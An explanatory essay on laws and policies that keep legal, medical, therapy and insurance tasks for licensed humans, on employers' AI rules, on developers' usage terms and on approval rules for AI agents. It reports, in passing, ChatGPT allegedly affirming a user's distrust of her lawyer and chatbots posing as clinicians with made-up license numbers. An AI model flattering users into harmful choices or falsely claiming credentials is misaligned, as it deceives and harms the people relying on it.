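The third request matters more than it may seem, because in many states the first notice only gives the tenant a deadline to pay or leave, and the lawsuit comes later, with a summons. A tenant who mistakes the summons for another notice and doesn't respond can lose the home by default judgment. A chatbot could prevent that by reading the document and explaining which one it is, but it would be applying the law to one person's situation.

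Whether advice counts as practicing law doesn't depend on whether it is correct, so a neighbor who gives perfect legal advice without a license may still be breaking the law. A tenant who asks a chatbot for legal advice does nothing wrong, because people may represent themselves. Any liability would fall on the company that runs the chatbot.

That company could argue that its chatbot resembles a self-help book, which courts have generally allowed publishers to sell. But unlike a book, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot responds to the facts that the tenant types in. This question arose in Texas in 1999, when a federal judge ruled that a program called *Quicken Family Lawyer* amounted to the practice of law. Within months, the legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A chatbot with a prominent warning might therefore be safe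 in Texas but open to challenge in a state without such an exemption.

### Taking the chatbots to court

The main test so far is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability insurance claim with Nippon and later asked her lawyer about reopening it, but he told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. According to the complaint, she then turned to ChatGPT. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* reports that the chatbot validated her distrust of him, and that she fired him and filed dozens of motions that courts found served no legitimate purpose.

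Nippon is suing OpenAI for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In its complaint, quoted in Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*, Nippon accepts that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam but objects that no state has admitted it to practice. On that theory, OpenAI could not defend itself by improving the model.

*Designed to Cross* likewise attributes the problem to design rather than hallucination, because OpenAI built no barrier to stop the chatbot from moving from information to advice. But such a barrier would also block good advice. If ChatGPT had told Dela Torre that the release was binding and that she should drop the matter, it would still have been applying the law to her case.

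Kalish (2026) points out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that Nippon relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although a newer 1917 statute forbidding corporations to provide legal services looks like the obvious fit. Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff, because laws against unauthorized practice are supposed to protect the person who gets the advice, and here the other side is suing over its legal bills. Nippon has also asked for a permanent injunction against ChatGPT giving individuals legal advice, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. An order that broad would affect the tenant as well. The case was still pending in October 2026.

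In March 2026, New York lawmakers were advancing a bill that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. State attorneys general have turned to existing licensing and consumer-protection laws to regulate AI, as PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes.

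Consumer-protection law applies a different test from licensing law. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalized an order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims unless it had evidence for them. DoNotPay could therefore make the claim under the order if its software improved enough, but a licensing law would not allow it on that basis.

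### Whom the line protects

Defenders of the rule against practicing law without a license say it protects customers. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) describes licensing as a way to maintain standards and protect the public from abuse and fraud. A client can also sue a careless lawyer for malpractice, and conversations with a lawyer are usually privileged.

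Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, give this defense some technical support. They argue that standard legal tests overstate how well AI serves people without lawyers, because an expert has already picked out the relevant facts in each question. Ordinary users bury those facts or leave them out. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 experiment in which models silently filled in missing details 41% of the time instead of asking. Some states, for example, require written notice before a tenant withholds rent. The tenant might not mention that all the complaints about the heating were by phone. The chatbot could then assume that the tenant had given written notice, and the tenant wouldn't know to object.

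But most tenants don't have a lawyer as an alternative to a chatbot. According to figures that Lou and Shin collected, about three-quarters of civil cases in state courts involve someone without a lawyer, and 98% of tenants in New York eviction proceedings had no lawyer in 2013. The second figure is out of date for New York City, which has since created a right to counsel for many tenants. For people who still have no lawyer, the fair comparison is between a chatbot's advice and no advice. The fact that lay users get worse answers doesn't settle whether they are better off with a chatbot, because a tenant who gets no advice and misses the deadline loses anyway.

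Enforcement records also give critics some reason for suspicion, because they suggest that most complaints came from someone other than injured customers. The law professor Deborah Rhode reported in 1981 that only about 2% of the unauthorized-practice matters in a national survey came from customers and involved a specific injury. That evidence is old, and people who get bad legal advice may never find out it was bad.

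Lawyers may use AI for almost any task, but people without a law license may not sell legal advice generated by AI. This arrangement could be meant to protect lawyers' income or to protect clients. Eviction cases help a little in distinguishing these motives, because lawyers earn almost nothing from tenants who can't pay them. A bar that cared only about income could let chatbots advise those tenants at almost no cost to its members.

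State laws mostly make no such exception, even for free help from people. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers such as pastors to help New Yorkers fill in a one-page answer to debt-collection lawsuits, and sued in 2022 because the state's law forbade it. A judge blocked enforcement on free-speech grounds, but an appeals court vacated that order in 2025. Because the service is free and its users are in debt, concern about bad advice explains the resistance better than lost fees do. But that concern would also justify testing a service on real eviction cases and licensing it if tenants did better with it than alone. England's solicitors' regulator has already licensed an AI-run law firm for small debt claims.

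## Medical boards, medical associations and health laws

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) supports the state boards that license and discipline American doctors, but has no such powers itself. In April 2024 it adopted guidance saying that doctors may use AI for almost any task and are responsible for the result. The American Bar Association issued a similar opinion for lawyers three months later. Several state legislatures have been stricter, reserving some health tasks for people, including therapy and the denial of insurance coverage.

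### The doctor answers for the tool

FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds the doctor "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. Doctors should know enough about a tool's design and training data to judge its reliability. They should tell patients when and how they use AI, get consent before applying it to a patient's care, and review any records it writes. Failing to apply human judgment to any AI output violates a doctor's professional duties.

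Doctors also need a reason for following or rejecting an AI's advice. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends antibiotics. A doctor who disagrees should write down why. Following the recommendation also requires a rationale beyond the software's usual accuracy, because following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. This requirement makes sense if the aim is to keep a person thinking about each patient, but not if only outcomes matter.

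Some software is too complex for anyone to explain step by step. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) didn't want to ban such software, because it may still help patients. The FSMB instead asks doctors for "a reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its recommendation, which in practice may be little more than a plausible guess.

The FSMB warns against using AI too little as well as too much. According to JD Supra, the report suggests that a doctor who ignores a tool that would improve patients' care could fall short of the standard of care.

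Many doctors use software that their employer chose. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) still holds the doctor responsible, mainly because medical boards regulate licensed people, not technology. It also treats AI like any other medical tool, and doctors have always been responsible for the tools they use. The FSMB says hospitals and insurers that select AI tools should train doctors, show them performance reports and review the tools regularly, but it cannot make them do so.

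According to the report, doctors accept responsibility once they choose to use AI. But a doctor whose hospital has built the software into its record system may have no real choice. Ben Green objects that oversight policies blame front-line staff who neither built nor chose the tool, and his objection applies here too.

The American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' association, would shift more of the liability away from doctors. Under its policy, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), an employer or insurer that requires doctors to use an AI system should bear all the liability if the requirement prevents them from reducing the risk. Developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses, and doctors with no reason to suspect a problem should not be liable for the tool's performance. The policy would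 benefit doctors, but it is also sensible to put liability on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. It doesn't directly contradict the FSMB's policy, since a board disciplines doctors while a court awards damages.

### New Mexico's version

The FSMB's report is only advice, but the New Mexico Medical Board can enforce its *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024), revised in August 2025. Under the policy, AI may augment the clinical reasoning of doctors and physician assistants but "must not replace" it. Violations can lead to a letter of concern, a reprimand, a fine, compulsory retraining, or the suspension or loss of a license.

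New Mexico is stricter than the FSMB about telling patients, since it requires licensees to disclose their use of AI and the FSMB only recommends it. It is more lenient about expertise, asking only for a basic understanding of AI. Its test for acceptable tools is also fairly loose. A tool qualifies if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized it, if it counts as decision-support software, or if it clearly discloses its intended use, limitations, training data and known biases. Read literally, the test could let a general-purpose chatbot qualify through good documentation alone.

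The disclosure duty is hard to apply because the policy defines AI so broadly. Its first example is an email spam filter, and it covers "workflow management" as well as diagnosis. A cautious doctor might wonder whether to tell patients about the clinic's scheduling software. The board decides case by case, so it can use common sense, but doctors have little certainty in advance.

### From doctors who use AI to AI without a doctor

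All of this assumes that a doctor is using the tool. The FSMB's 2024 report left open what should happen when no doctor is involved. It advised boards to check how their state's law defines the "practice of medicine" so they could continue to oversee those who provide care, "human or otherwise".

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them. That is one narrow task, but a speaker from the FSMB, giving personal views, described broader examples in an August 2026 talk to regulators, *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*. UpDoc, an AI agent that the FDA cleared in December 2025, adjusts insulin doses and orders lab tests between appointments, within limits that a clinician sets. In Utah, the company Doctronic has been testing automated prescription renewals. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May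 2026 over companion chatbots that posed as licensed clinicians and made up state license numbers when asked.

A board can at least question the clinician who set UpDoc's limits, but a chatbot that treats the public directly may have no such clinician.

The FSMB responded in May 2026 by setting up a workgroup focused particularly on AI that performs clinical functions "with limited or no direct physician supervision". According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, the group will review evidence on safety and effectiveness, examine services sold directly to consumers, and draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards. It will also consider "applicable standards of care for AI tools". Boards normally use a standard of care to judge practitioners, so this wording suggests they might one day judge software in a similar way. The workgroup's report is due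 in April 2027.

By then other officials may have made some of the decisions. As the FSMB speaker noted, Utah's AI office, not its medical board, authorized the prescription pilot. By June 2026 Delaware, Kansas and Texas had also passed laws creating health AI sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules, and seven more states had bills pending. Most boards have been slower. A review of public minutes from 63 boards found that only 24 had put AI on an agenda since 2023. Washington's medical commission was drafting a policy that only humans can hold a license.

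### Whether AI can hold a medical license

In March 2026 Roxanne Tyroch, a doctor, submitted a resolution to the American Medical Association's private practice section. It asked the association to write two model laws. One would declare that AI "will not be used as a prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician", and the other would prohibit the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". The second law's target is odd because state boards, not the FSMB, issue licenses.

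To justify the resolution, Tyroch cited the Utah pilot, a bill in Congress to let FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs, and a model law for autonomous AI providers from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group. None of these is evidence that AI had harmed a patient or made more mistakes than a doctor. The resolution also credits AI with helping rural doctors provide care similar to that in cities.

The same wording went to the House of Delegates, the AMA's policymaking body, as Resolution 246, which appears in the AMA's *Reference Committee B* (2026). An AMA committee grouped it with two similar resolutions, one titled "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence".

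The delegates adopted a milder policy in June. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA will lobby for laws on autonomous and semiautonomous AI in diagnosis, prescribing and other care. The laws would require these tools to be part of a physician-led team, work "at the direction of the treating physician", and have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. The delegates asked only for a study of licensing.

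The requirement for a treating physician is separate from the requirement for evidence, so a service that renewed prescriptions without a doctor would fail the physician requirement no matter how strong its evidence was.

The AMA then issued two frameworks. In the first, in August, it insisted that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). In the second, in October, it held that AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). In November it announced a new policy under the title *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. In its press release, the AMA described the policy as a clear line between AI as a tool and what it regards as the practice of medicine.

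The October and November positions are compatible if AI can earn more authority only under a licensed doctor. But then no evidence of AI's accuracy would ever be enough to drop the requirement for a doctor, so something other than accuracy has to justify it. Accountability might, since a board can end a doctor's career. However, a state could also revoke a company's permission to sell a medical service, which might worry the company just as much.

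Professional income is another possible explanation. The AMA has long opposed letting nurse practitioners work without doctors, and the June 2026 agenda included a recommendation to keep, with amendments, a policy against it in veterans' hospitals. Since the AMA wants a doctor in charge of both nurses and software, it is probably not reacting to a particular weakness of AI. It may sincerely believe that physician-led care is safer, but requiring a doctor also keeps the work for its members.

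### Illinois reserves therapy

In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. A company may not offer AI therapy to the public, and a therapist may not let AI conduct the treatment itself. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

| AI may | AI may not |
|---|---|
| Schedule appointments and send reminders | Make therapeutic decisions independently |
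| Process bills and insurance claims | Communicate with clients as part of therapy |
| Prepare records, including therapy notes | Detect emotions or mental states |
| Draft a treatment plan for the therapist to review and approve | Produce a treatment plan that the therapist doesn't review |

A therapist who records or transcribes a session and wants to use AI to help with the notes must first give the client a written explanation and get the client's consent.

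The law allows AI to draft a treatment plan but not to send a client a few supportive words, even though the plan is more consequential. This is probably because a therapist can correct a plan before it reaches the client, but can only read a live conversation after it has happened. That reason fits the argument about catching errors, but the ban on detecting emotions doesn't. Suppose software privately alerts a therapist that a client's last three sessions suggest growing despair. The therapist could check the transcripts and ignore a false alarm, but the law appears to forbid the alert.

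The act's stated purpose is to protect consumers from unlicensed or unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". It has no exception for a chatbot that does well in clinical trials. As with unauthorized practice of law, the offense is treating people without a license, regardless of how good the treatment is.

The law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. It is less clear whether it covers general-purpose chatbots. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce may get much the same conversation as a user of a therapy app, but OpenAI doesn't advertise ChatGPT as therapy. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app built for mental health, had blocked users in Illinois, and that its makers complained that the law left unregulated chatbots alone. The makers have an obvious interest,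 but their complaint is a good one, because a ban that depends partly on what a company claims to offer may push people from specialized products to general ones.

Nevada had passed a similar law two months earlier. It bars mental health providers from using AI in direct care but allows administrative uses. It also bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care.

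### Insurance denials need a clinician

Health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves that decision for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue. AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The person who decides must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

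That list matters because a doctor's signature alone may say little about how carefully a claim was reviewed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system that let them reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor technically made every decision. California's law makes such a process harder to defend, but it sets no minimum review time, and an insurer's doctor could still skim an AI summary and agree with it.

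The restriction applies only to denials, so an insurer can apparently still let software approve a request at once. This is a sensible use of the expected-harm argument, since a mistaken approval costs the insurer money while a mistaken denial may leave a patient without treatment. The insurer also has a financial reason to correct mistaken approvals and much less reason to look for mistaken denials.

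AMA policy draws the same distinction. In the version Tyroch reprints, any automated recommendation to deny or limit care should go to a doctor in the relevant specialty who is licensed in the patient's state. In June 2026 the AMA opposed replacing physician review of coverage with autonomous or semiautonomous AI, and called for audits at least once a year. Doctors have less of a conflict of interest here than on licensing, though they are paid for the care that insurers approve.

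Two later laws take different approaches:

- **Texas**, since September 2025, bars the companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision even in part. They may use AI for administrative support and to detect fraud. It isn't obvious whether a summary of the patient's records is administrative support or part of the decision.
- **Arizona**, since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial personally and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. That covers a nurse's recommendation or a consultant's as well as a computer's, so nobody has to argue over what counts as AI.

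### Federal limits on the state laws

Older federal law limits the reach of these insurance rules. It generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Two people in Los Angeles with the same illness and the same insurance company named on their cards may therefore have different rights to a human decision.

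Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate left it out of the final bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't overturn any of them, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. In August 2026 the FSMB speaker still described federal limits on state AI regulation as proposals.

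Illinois may be better able than most states to defend its law, because the law mostly covers who needs a license, and states have regulated the professions for well over a century. A company could still argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech, as Upsolve argued about its volunteers' legal advice in New York.

### The reasons given in the texts

| Rule | What a person must do | Stated reason |
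|---|---|---|
| FSMB report | Judge every AI output | Boards regulate doctors, not tools; risk rises as AI comes closer to practicing medicine |
| New Mexico policy | Do the clinical reasoning | Bias, overreliance, misinformation and loss of patients' trust |
| AMA policies, June 2026 | Direct autonomous tools; review denials | Opaque reasoning, bias and uncertain long-term effects |
| Illinois law | Provide the therapy | Protection from unlicensed and unqualified providers |
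| California law | Deny care as medically unnecessary | None in the provision itself |

None of the five cites a measured error rate for AI. The only disciplinary statistic in the FSMB report is that 6% of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019 were based on doctors' failure to keep adequate records.

This was somewhat excusable in early 2024, because the tools were changing quickly and the FSMB thought rules for specific applications would soon be out of date. It is less excusable for a rule that bars a task indefinitely. California comes closest to requiring evidence, since insurers must periodically review how their AI tools perform and revise them to improve accuracy. But the law sets no required level of accuracy, and even a tool with a perfect record would not be allowed to deny a claim.

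## Company lists of prohibited uses

Employers' restrictions on AI mostly cover what staff may type into it and which products they may use. Few employers ban AI for a whole task. Most company policies are private, so the best evidence comes from templates that law firms publish and from the few employers that have put their rules online.

### The usual clauses

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Driven Tools in the Workplace Policy (with Acknowledgment)* is a model policy that O'Keefe, Young and Morris, lawyers at the American firm Proskauer Rose, wrote in 2023 for private employers to adapt. Staff may not put trade secrets or confidential business information, whether the company's or a client's, into an AI tool. They may use only the products on an approved-tools list, which also specifies the departments and jobs each product is for. In the stricter of two versions, they must request access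 even to a listed product and explain what they want it for. The rules also apply on personal devices, and employees who break them can lose their jobs.

Only two clauses deal with particular tasks, and neither bans the task outright. Staff must get written consent from human resources before they use AI for personnel decisions, and a supervisor's approval before they publish anything AI has generated.

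These two clauses address legal risks and have little to do with hallucinations. The drafters tie the personnel clause to laws such as New York City's, which since July 2023 has barred employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless it has had a bias audit in the past year. They included the publishing clause because AI output might infringe someone's copyright, which a supervisor who only checks the facts would miss.

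The model policy is also loosely worded in places. It bars staff from ever relying on AI for "important inquiries", which could mean almost any inquiry or very few. It defines an AI tool as software that can "independently change its own analytical methods". A chatbot's underlying model stays the same until its developer updates it, so an employee could argue that the policy doesn't cover ChatGPT, even though it names ChatGPT as an example.

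### Four employers' own rules

The California Department of General Services' *Acceptable Use of GenAI* (2026) is the broadest of the four published policies and covers every agency in the state's executive branch. The other three come from companies: the *AI Tools Usage Policy* of Voyager Technologies, a space and defense business; the general computer-use policy of GitLab, which makes software for programmers; and the *AI Agent Use Policy* (2025) of Convictional, a small software company.

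| Employer | Data that staff may not enter | Tools they may not use | Tasks that AI may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Confidential, sensitive or personal information, unless the agency has approved the system | Accounts or equipment that the state hasn't approved | Create fraud, deepfakes and other harmful content; supply the basis for a decision without human verification |
| Voyager | Confidential client data, personal information and classified information, unless the company has approved the tool for it | Personal AI accounts | None, but staff must verify output before external use |
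| GitLab | The most sensitive class of data, on systems not approved for it | Browser extensions and some add-ons that the company hasn't authorized | None specific to AI |
| Convictional | Customers' personal information, passwords and confidential business data, unless explicitly approved | New AI tools that the chief executive hasn't approved | Contact customers or change their data without human review |

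Restrictions on data and tools are the most common, and the two are closely linked because an approved tool is largely one that the employer trusts with its data. At Voyager, every employee can use every tool the company provides, but a client's document may be allowed in one product and forbidden in another.

GitLab's policy doesn't mention AI. It treats a chatbot like any other outside software that might expose company data, which supports the argument that old confidentiality rules can often be enough to cover AI use. GitLab does have AI guidance for particular teams. *Add AI usage guidelines for UX*, written for product designers, covers user research, writing and prototypes, and says AI should assist human judgment, not replace it.

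Most of the content that California forbids staff to generate with AI, such as phishing messages, would be just as wrong if a person wrote it. One exception is "information that lacks broad factual verification or consensus". This rule is presumably aimed at misinformation, but read literally, it would stop a state epidemiologist from using AI to draft a memo on a new virus.

California's staff also may not label AI-created content as their own, although lawyers in most courts can sign AI-drafted briefs.

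*AI Usage Policies Revisited*, a December 2025 post from another law firm, Morgan Lewis, lists five common prohibitions. Three concern data, and one bars the use of personal accounts for company business. The fifth concerns a task. It bars staff from using generative AI to create an invention or other proprietary work "without sufficient human involvement, verification, and judgment". A likely reason is that American law recognizes only human inventors and authors, so a company that let AI do all the inventing might be unable to patent the result. More capable AI makes this problem worse, because the person has less left to contribute.

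### What studies of many policies can add

Four policies are a small sample, and employers that publish their rules may be less strict than those that don't. Researchers have collected many more policies, but their studies don't yet show how common each kind of prohibition is.

The largest collection is *IGGA* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025), which contains 160 company guidelines and policy statements from 14 industries. The documents are short, averaging about 650 words each and totaling 104,565. The researchers counted words and measured how similar the industries' vocabularies were, finding, for example, that finance and health care both emphasize data security and compliance. But a word count can't separate a ban from a permission, since "confidential" appears both in a warning to keep client files out of a chatbot and in a notice that a tool is safe for them. To identify the bans,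 someone would have to read the 160 documents and code each rule.

Two other studies did code rules by hand, though mostly outside ordinary companies. *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* (2025) covers 46 university documents. It looked for privacy and security rules, so its count can't show whether such rules outnumber limits on tasks. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) compares news organizations with universities and separates suggested uses from warnings and binding requirements, such as disclosing AI use. That is closer to what is needed, but newsrooms and universities care more than most organizations about who wrote a text.

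The survey in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) offers a small additional hint. It asked people which limits their employers put on ChatGPT. The options were restricting it to certain users, requiring training, limiting how confidential the documents used with it could be, and limiting how people shared its output. None of the options banned a task, so the researchers evidently expected company rules to cover access and data, as the published ones do.

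### The bans of 2023 and what replaced them

Samsung's ban, which Judge Vaden cited when writing a confidentiality order for the trade court, came after employees used ChatGPT to save time. One pasted in confidential source code to fix a faulty database. Another entered an entire meeting to turn it into minutes. On May 1, 2023, Samsung told staff that it was banning tools like ChatGPT and that anyone who broke its security rules could lose their job, according to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023).

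Samsung banned ChatGPT because employees who used it to fix a database and write minutes had put company secrets on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could use what people typed to train its models. Nobody complained about the quality of ChatGPT's work. Samsung soon described the ban as temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarizing documents. Amazon had taken a milder step in January 2023, when it warned staff not to upload confidential information.

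Several large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, restricted ChatGPT in early 2023. Banks hold customers' financial data and must keep records of many staff communications, which is hard to do when employees use a public chatbot. The banks later moved to controlled versions. In 2024, JPMorgan began giving staff LLM Suite, an internal platform that runs models from outside developers. Goldman extended its own AI assistant across the company in 2025.

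When these widely publicized bans appeared, most organizations had hardly any rules on AI. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, found in 2023 that only 10% of organizations had a formal, comprehensive policy on generative AI. Jiao and colleagues cite a Conference Board report in which 26% of organizations had some policy and another 23% were writing one. For many workers, the first official rule on AI was probably a new restriction, even if it allowed most uses.

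Samsung kept its restrictions for about three years. Nam's *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Device Experience division, which makes phones and appliances, began letting employees use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude. The chip division, where Korean media said the 2023 leaks occurred, had no date for access yet. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), published on June 21, announced access for all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea, including the chip division, and for Device Experience staff worldwide. Codex writes and debugs code, the kind of work that had led to the leaks.

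Samsung's reversal fits the idea that a secure system should end a ban based on confidentiality, since OpenAI sells it a business version with data protection and controls over who can use it. The timing fits less well, because OpenAI has offered a business version since August 2023 and Samsung waited almost three more years. Better security made the change possible, but Samsung's stated reason was productivity. It wanted staff to choose the best tool for their work and stop depending on its in-house system, Gauss. Its chairman had also recently called for faster adoption. Samsung supplies memory chips for OpenAI's data centers too, which gave the two companies another reason to work together.

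Six months earlier, the law firm Morgan Lewis had also reported that policies were becoming more permissive, with businesses allowing generative AI for work where they might once have prohibited it. The post gives the firm's impression of its field, without a count of policies. That impression fits the cases of Samsung and the banks, though companies that lift a ban are more likely to announce it than companies that keep one.

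### Clients and insurers

A company may have to follow AI restrictions set by its clients. Corporate clients often send their law firms written instructions, known as outside counsel guidelines, and many of these now cover AI. One client may forbid generative AI on its cases without written consent, while another expects the firm to use it and bill fewer hours, so lawyers at the same firm can work under different rules.

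According to Morgan Lewis, company policies commonly require staff to get a customer's written consent before using its data with generative tools, and a client may also have to approve AI-generated content in the work it receives. Even if the software improves, these restrictions stay until the client agrees to lift them. The client has some reason to agree, since it pays for the extra hours the restrictions add.

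Insurers can refuse to cover losses caused by a company's use of AI, though they can't forbid that use. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect company directors and professionals.

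Suppose a toy maker publishes an AI-written advertisement that falsely accuses a competitor of selling dangerous toys. General liability insurance might ordinarily cover the competitor's claim, but if the policy excludes generative AI, the toy maker could have to pay it alone. An exclusion that depends on whether AI wrote the text may apply even if a manager read and approved the advertisement. In that case, human approval would make a claim less likely but would not restore coverage.

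Insurers set prices from past claims, and they have few involving generative AI. Their caution may reflect a lack of data more than evidence that AI is especially dangerous. If so, they will probably narrow the exclusions or charge less to remove them as they collect more claims data.

### The AI developers' terms

The companies that make the models also restrict what customers may do with them. The three largest American developers all require some human involvement in high-stakes uses, but the amount varies. Their current terms are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*.

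| Developer | Restricted use | Human involvement required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a license | "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" |
| OpenAI | Automating high-stakes actions in areas such as law, medicine, employment and credit | "human review" |
| Anthropic | Recommendations about an individual in 11 areas, including law, medicine, finance and employment | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each one and be able to change it |
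| Google | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in areas such as law, health care and employment | "human supervision" |

Google's requirement is the loosest, because a person who watches overall results on a screen and never reads individual decisions could arguably meet it. Anthropic requires review before the advice reaches the person or anyone acts on the decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a license if the law requires one. The person affected must also learn that AI was involved.

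OpenAI has narrowed its clause on licensed advice. The October 2025 version barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement, which seemed to stop users from asking ChatGPT about their own legal or medical problems. The law firm Baker Donelson explained in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that ChatGPT would still answer such questions. The version in force since November 20, 2026, applies to people who build or offer tools for others, so a tenant can ask ChatGPT how to fight an eviction without breaking the clause.

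A start-up that uses OpenAI's model to advise tenants must involve a lawyer, but ChatGPT can give a tenant similar advice without one, because the policy binds OpenAI's customers and not OpenAI itself. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the earlier clause as a way to shift liability to users. Liability explains the difference better than safety does, since the same mistake puts the tenant at the same risk on either site.

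Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. It is looser than the last version about who can do the reviewing. The text ConductAtlas captured in March required "a qualified professional in that field", so an experienced employee without a professional title may now have a better claim to qualify. The current policy seems stricter about which uses it covers. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* limited these requirements to output meant for consumers, while the current list explicitly includes employers who use AI to screen applicants, set shifts or evaluate workers.

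Internal drafting, research and summaries are exempt as long as they aren't the final recommendation. A manager can ask Claude to summarize a worker's sales figures without triggering the rule, but the rule applies if the manager asks whether to dismiss the worker. As with judges, a summary that leaves out the worker's sick leave could largely determine the manager's decision before the regulated step begins.

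Anthropic also lets software make some favorable decisions without a reviewer where the law permits, such as paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered or granting a public benefit. A partial payment doesn't count as favorable. California's law on insurance denials makes the same distinction between favorable and unfavorable decisions. Anthropic's exemption doesn't cover approving a loan, a tenancy or a job application. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but giving one applicant a flat or a job usually means refusing another, and a loan can hurt a borrower who can't repay it.

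Anthropic bans customers from using its products to "make or suggest decisions" about arrests, charges, sentences or early release, although courts may use them for legal research. This is stricter than most of the guidance for American judges. Dixon and colleagues would allow AI to help with pretrial release if the judge takes great care, but a judge who asked Claude whether to release a defendant would break Anthropic's terms. Anthropic can agree on different restrictions with some government customers, so the ban may not apply to all of them.

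These rules are hard to enforce. A developer can monitor how customers use its models and suspend their accounts, but it usually can't see whether a lawyer read the answer before the client did.

### What an agent may do without asking

An AI agent can pay the wrong supplier or delete the wrong file before anyone notices, so companies that use agents have to decide which actions need approval.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, advises customers to sort an agent's actions into three groups. The agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone, may take medium-risk actions if it notifies a person, and must wait for explicit approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. In separate advice, AWS says financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders need stricter approval than routine changes.

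Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund $40 and erase a saved address. An AI agent can look up the order alone, but a person should approve the payment, the deletion and the confirmation email, because these can be hard to undo. Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the company's systems, so a shop that keeps backups for a month could reasonably let the agent delete the address alone. The shop can't do much to take back a promise in an email once the customer has read it.

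Convictional's policy for its own employees is simpler and stricter. It starts from the principle that "You are responsible for everything an agent does on your behalf." Agents may write code, draft emails, do research and analyze data. They need human review of each action to communicate with customers, change customers' data or access the systems that run the live product, and they need an employee's approval for each message they send as that employee. The policy also requires review before any action that affects other people, which would normally include paying them, though it doesn't mention payments by name.

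Under another clause, employees must not approve actions they don't understand. Buchanan expected something close to this of managers in 1976. The rule is hard to follow for a non-programmer who has to approve a database change.

Reviewing each action also takes time. If an agent drafts 200 customer replies a day and each takes a minute to check, the reviewer spends more than three hours a day on them. A larger company might let the agent send routine replies, such as delivery dates, and review only those about refunds and complaints. Convictional makes no such exception, perhaps because a small company can manage without one. Its rules for trying new software are looser. An employee may start experimenting with a new tool if the chief executive takes longer than 24 hours to approve it.

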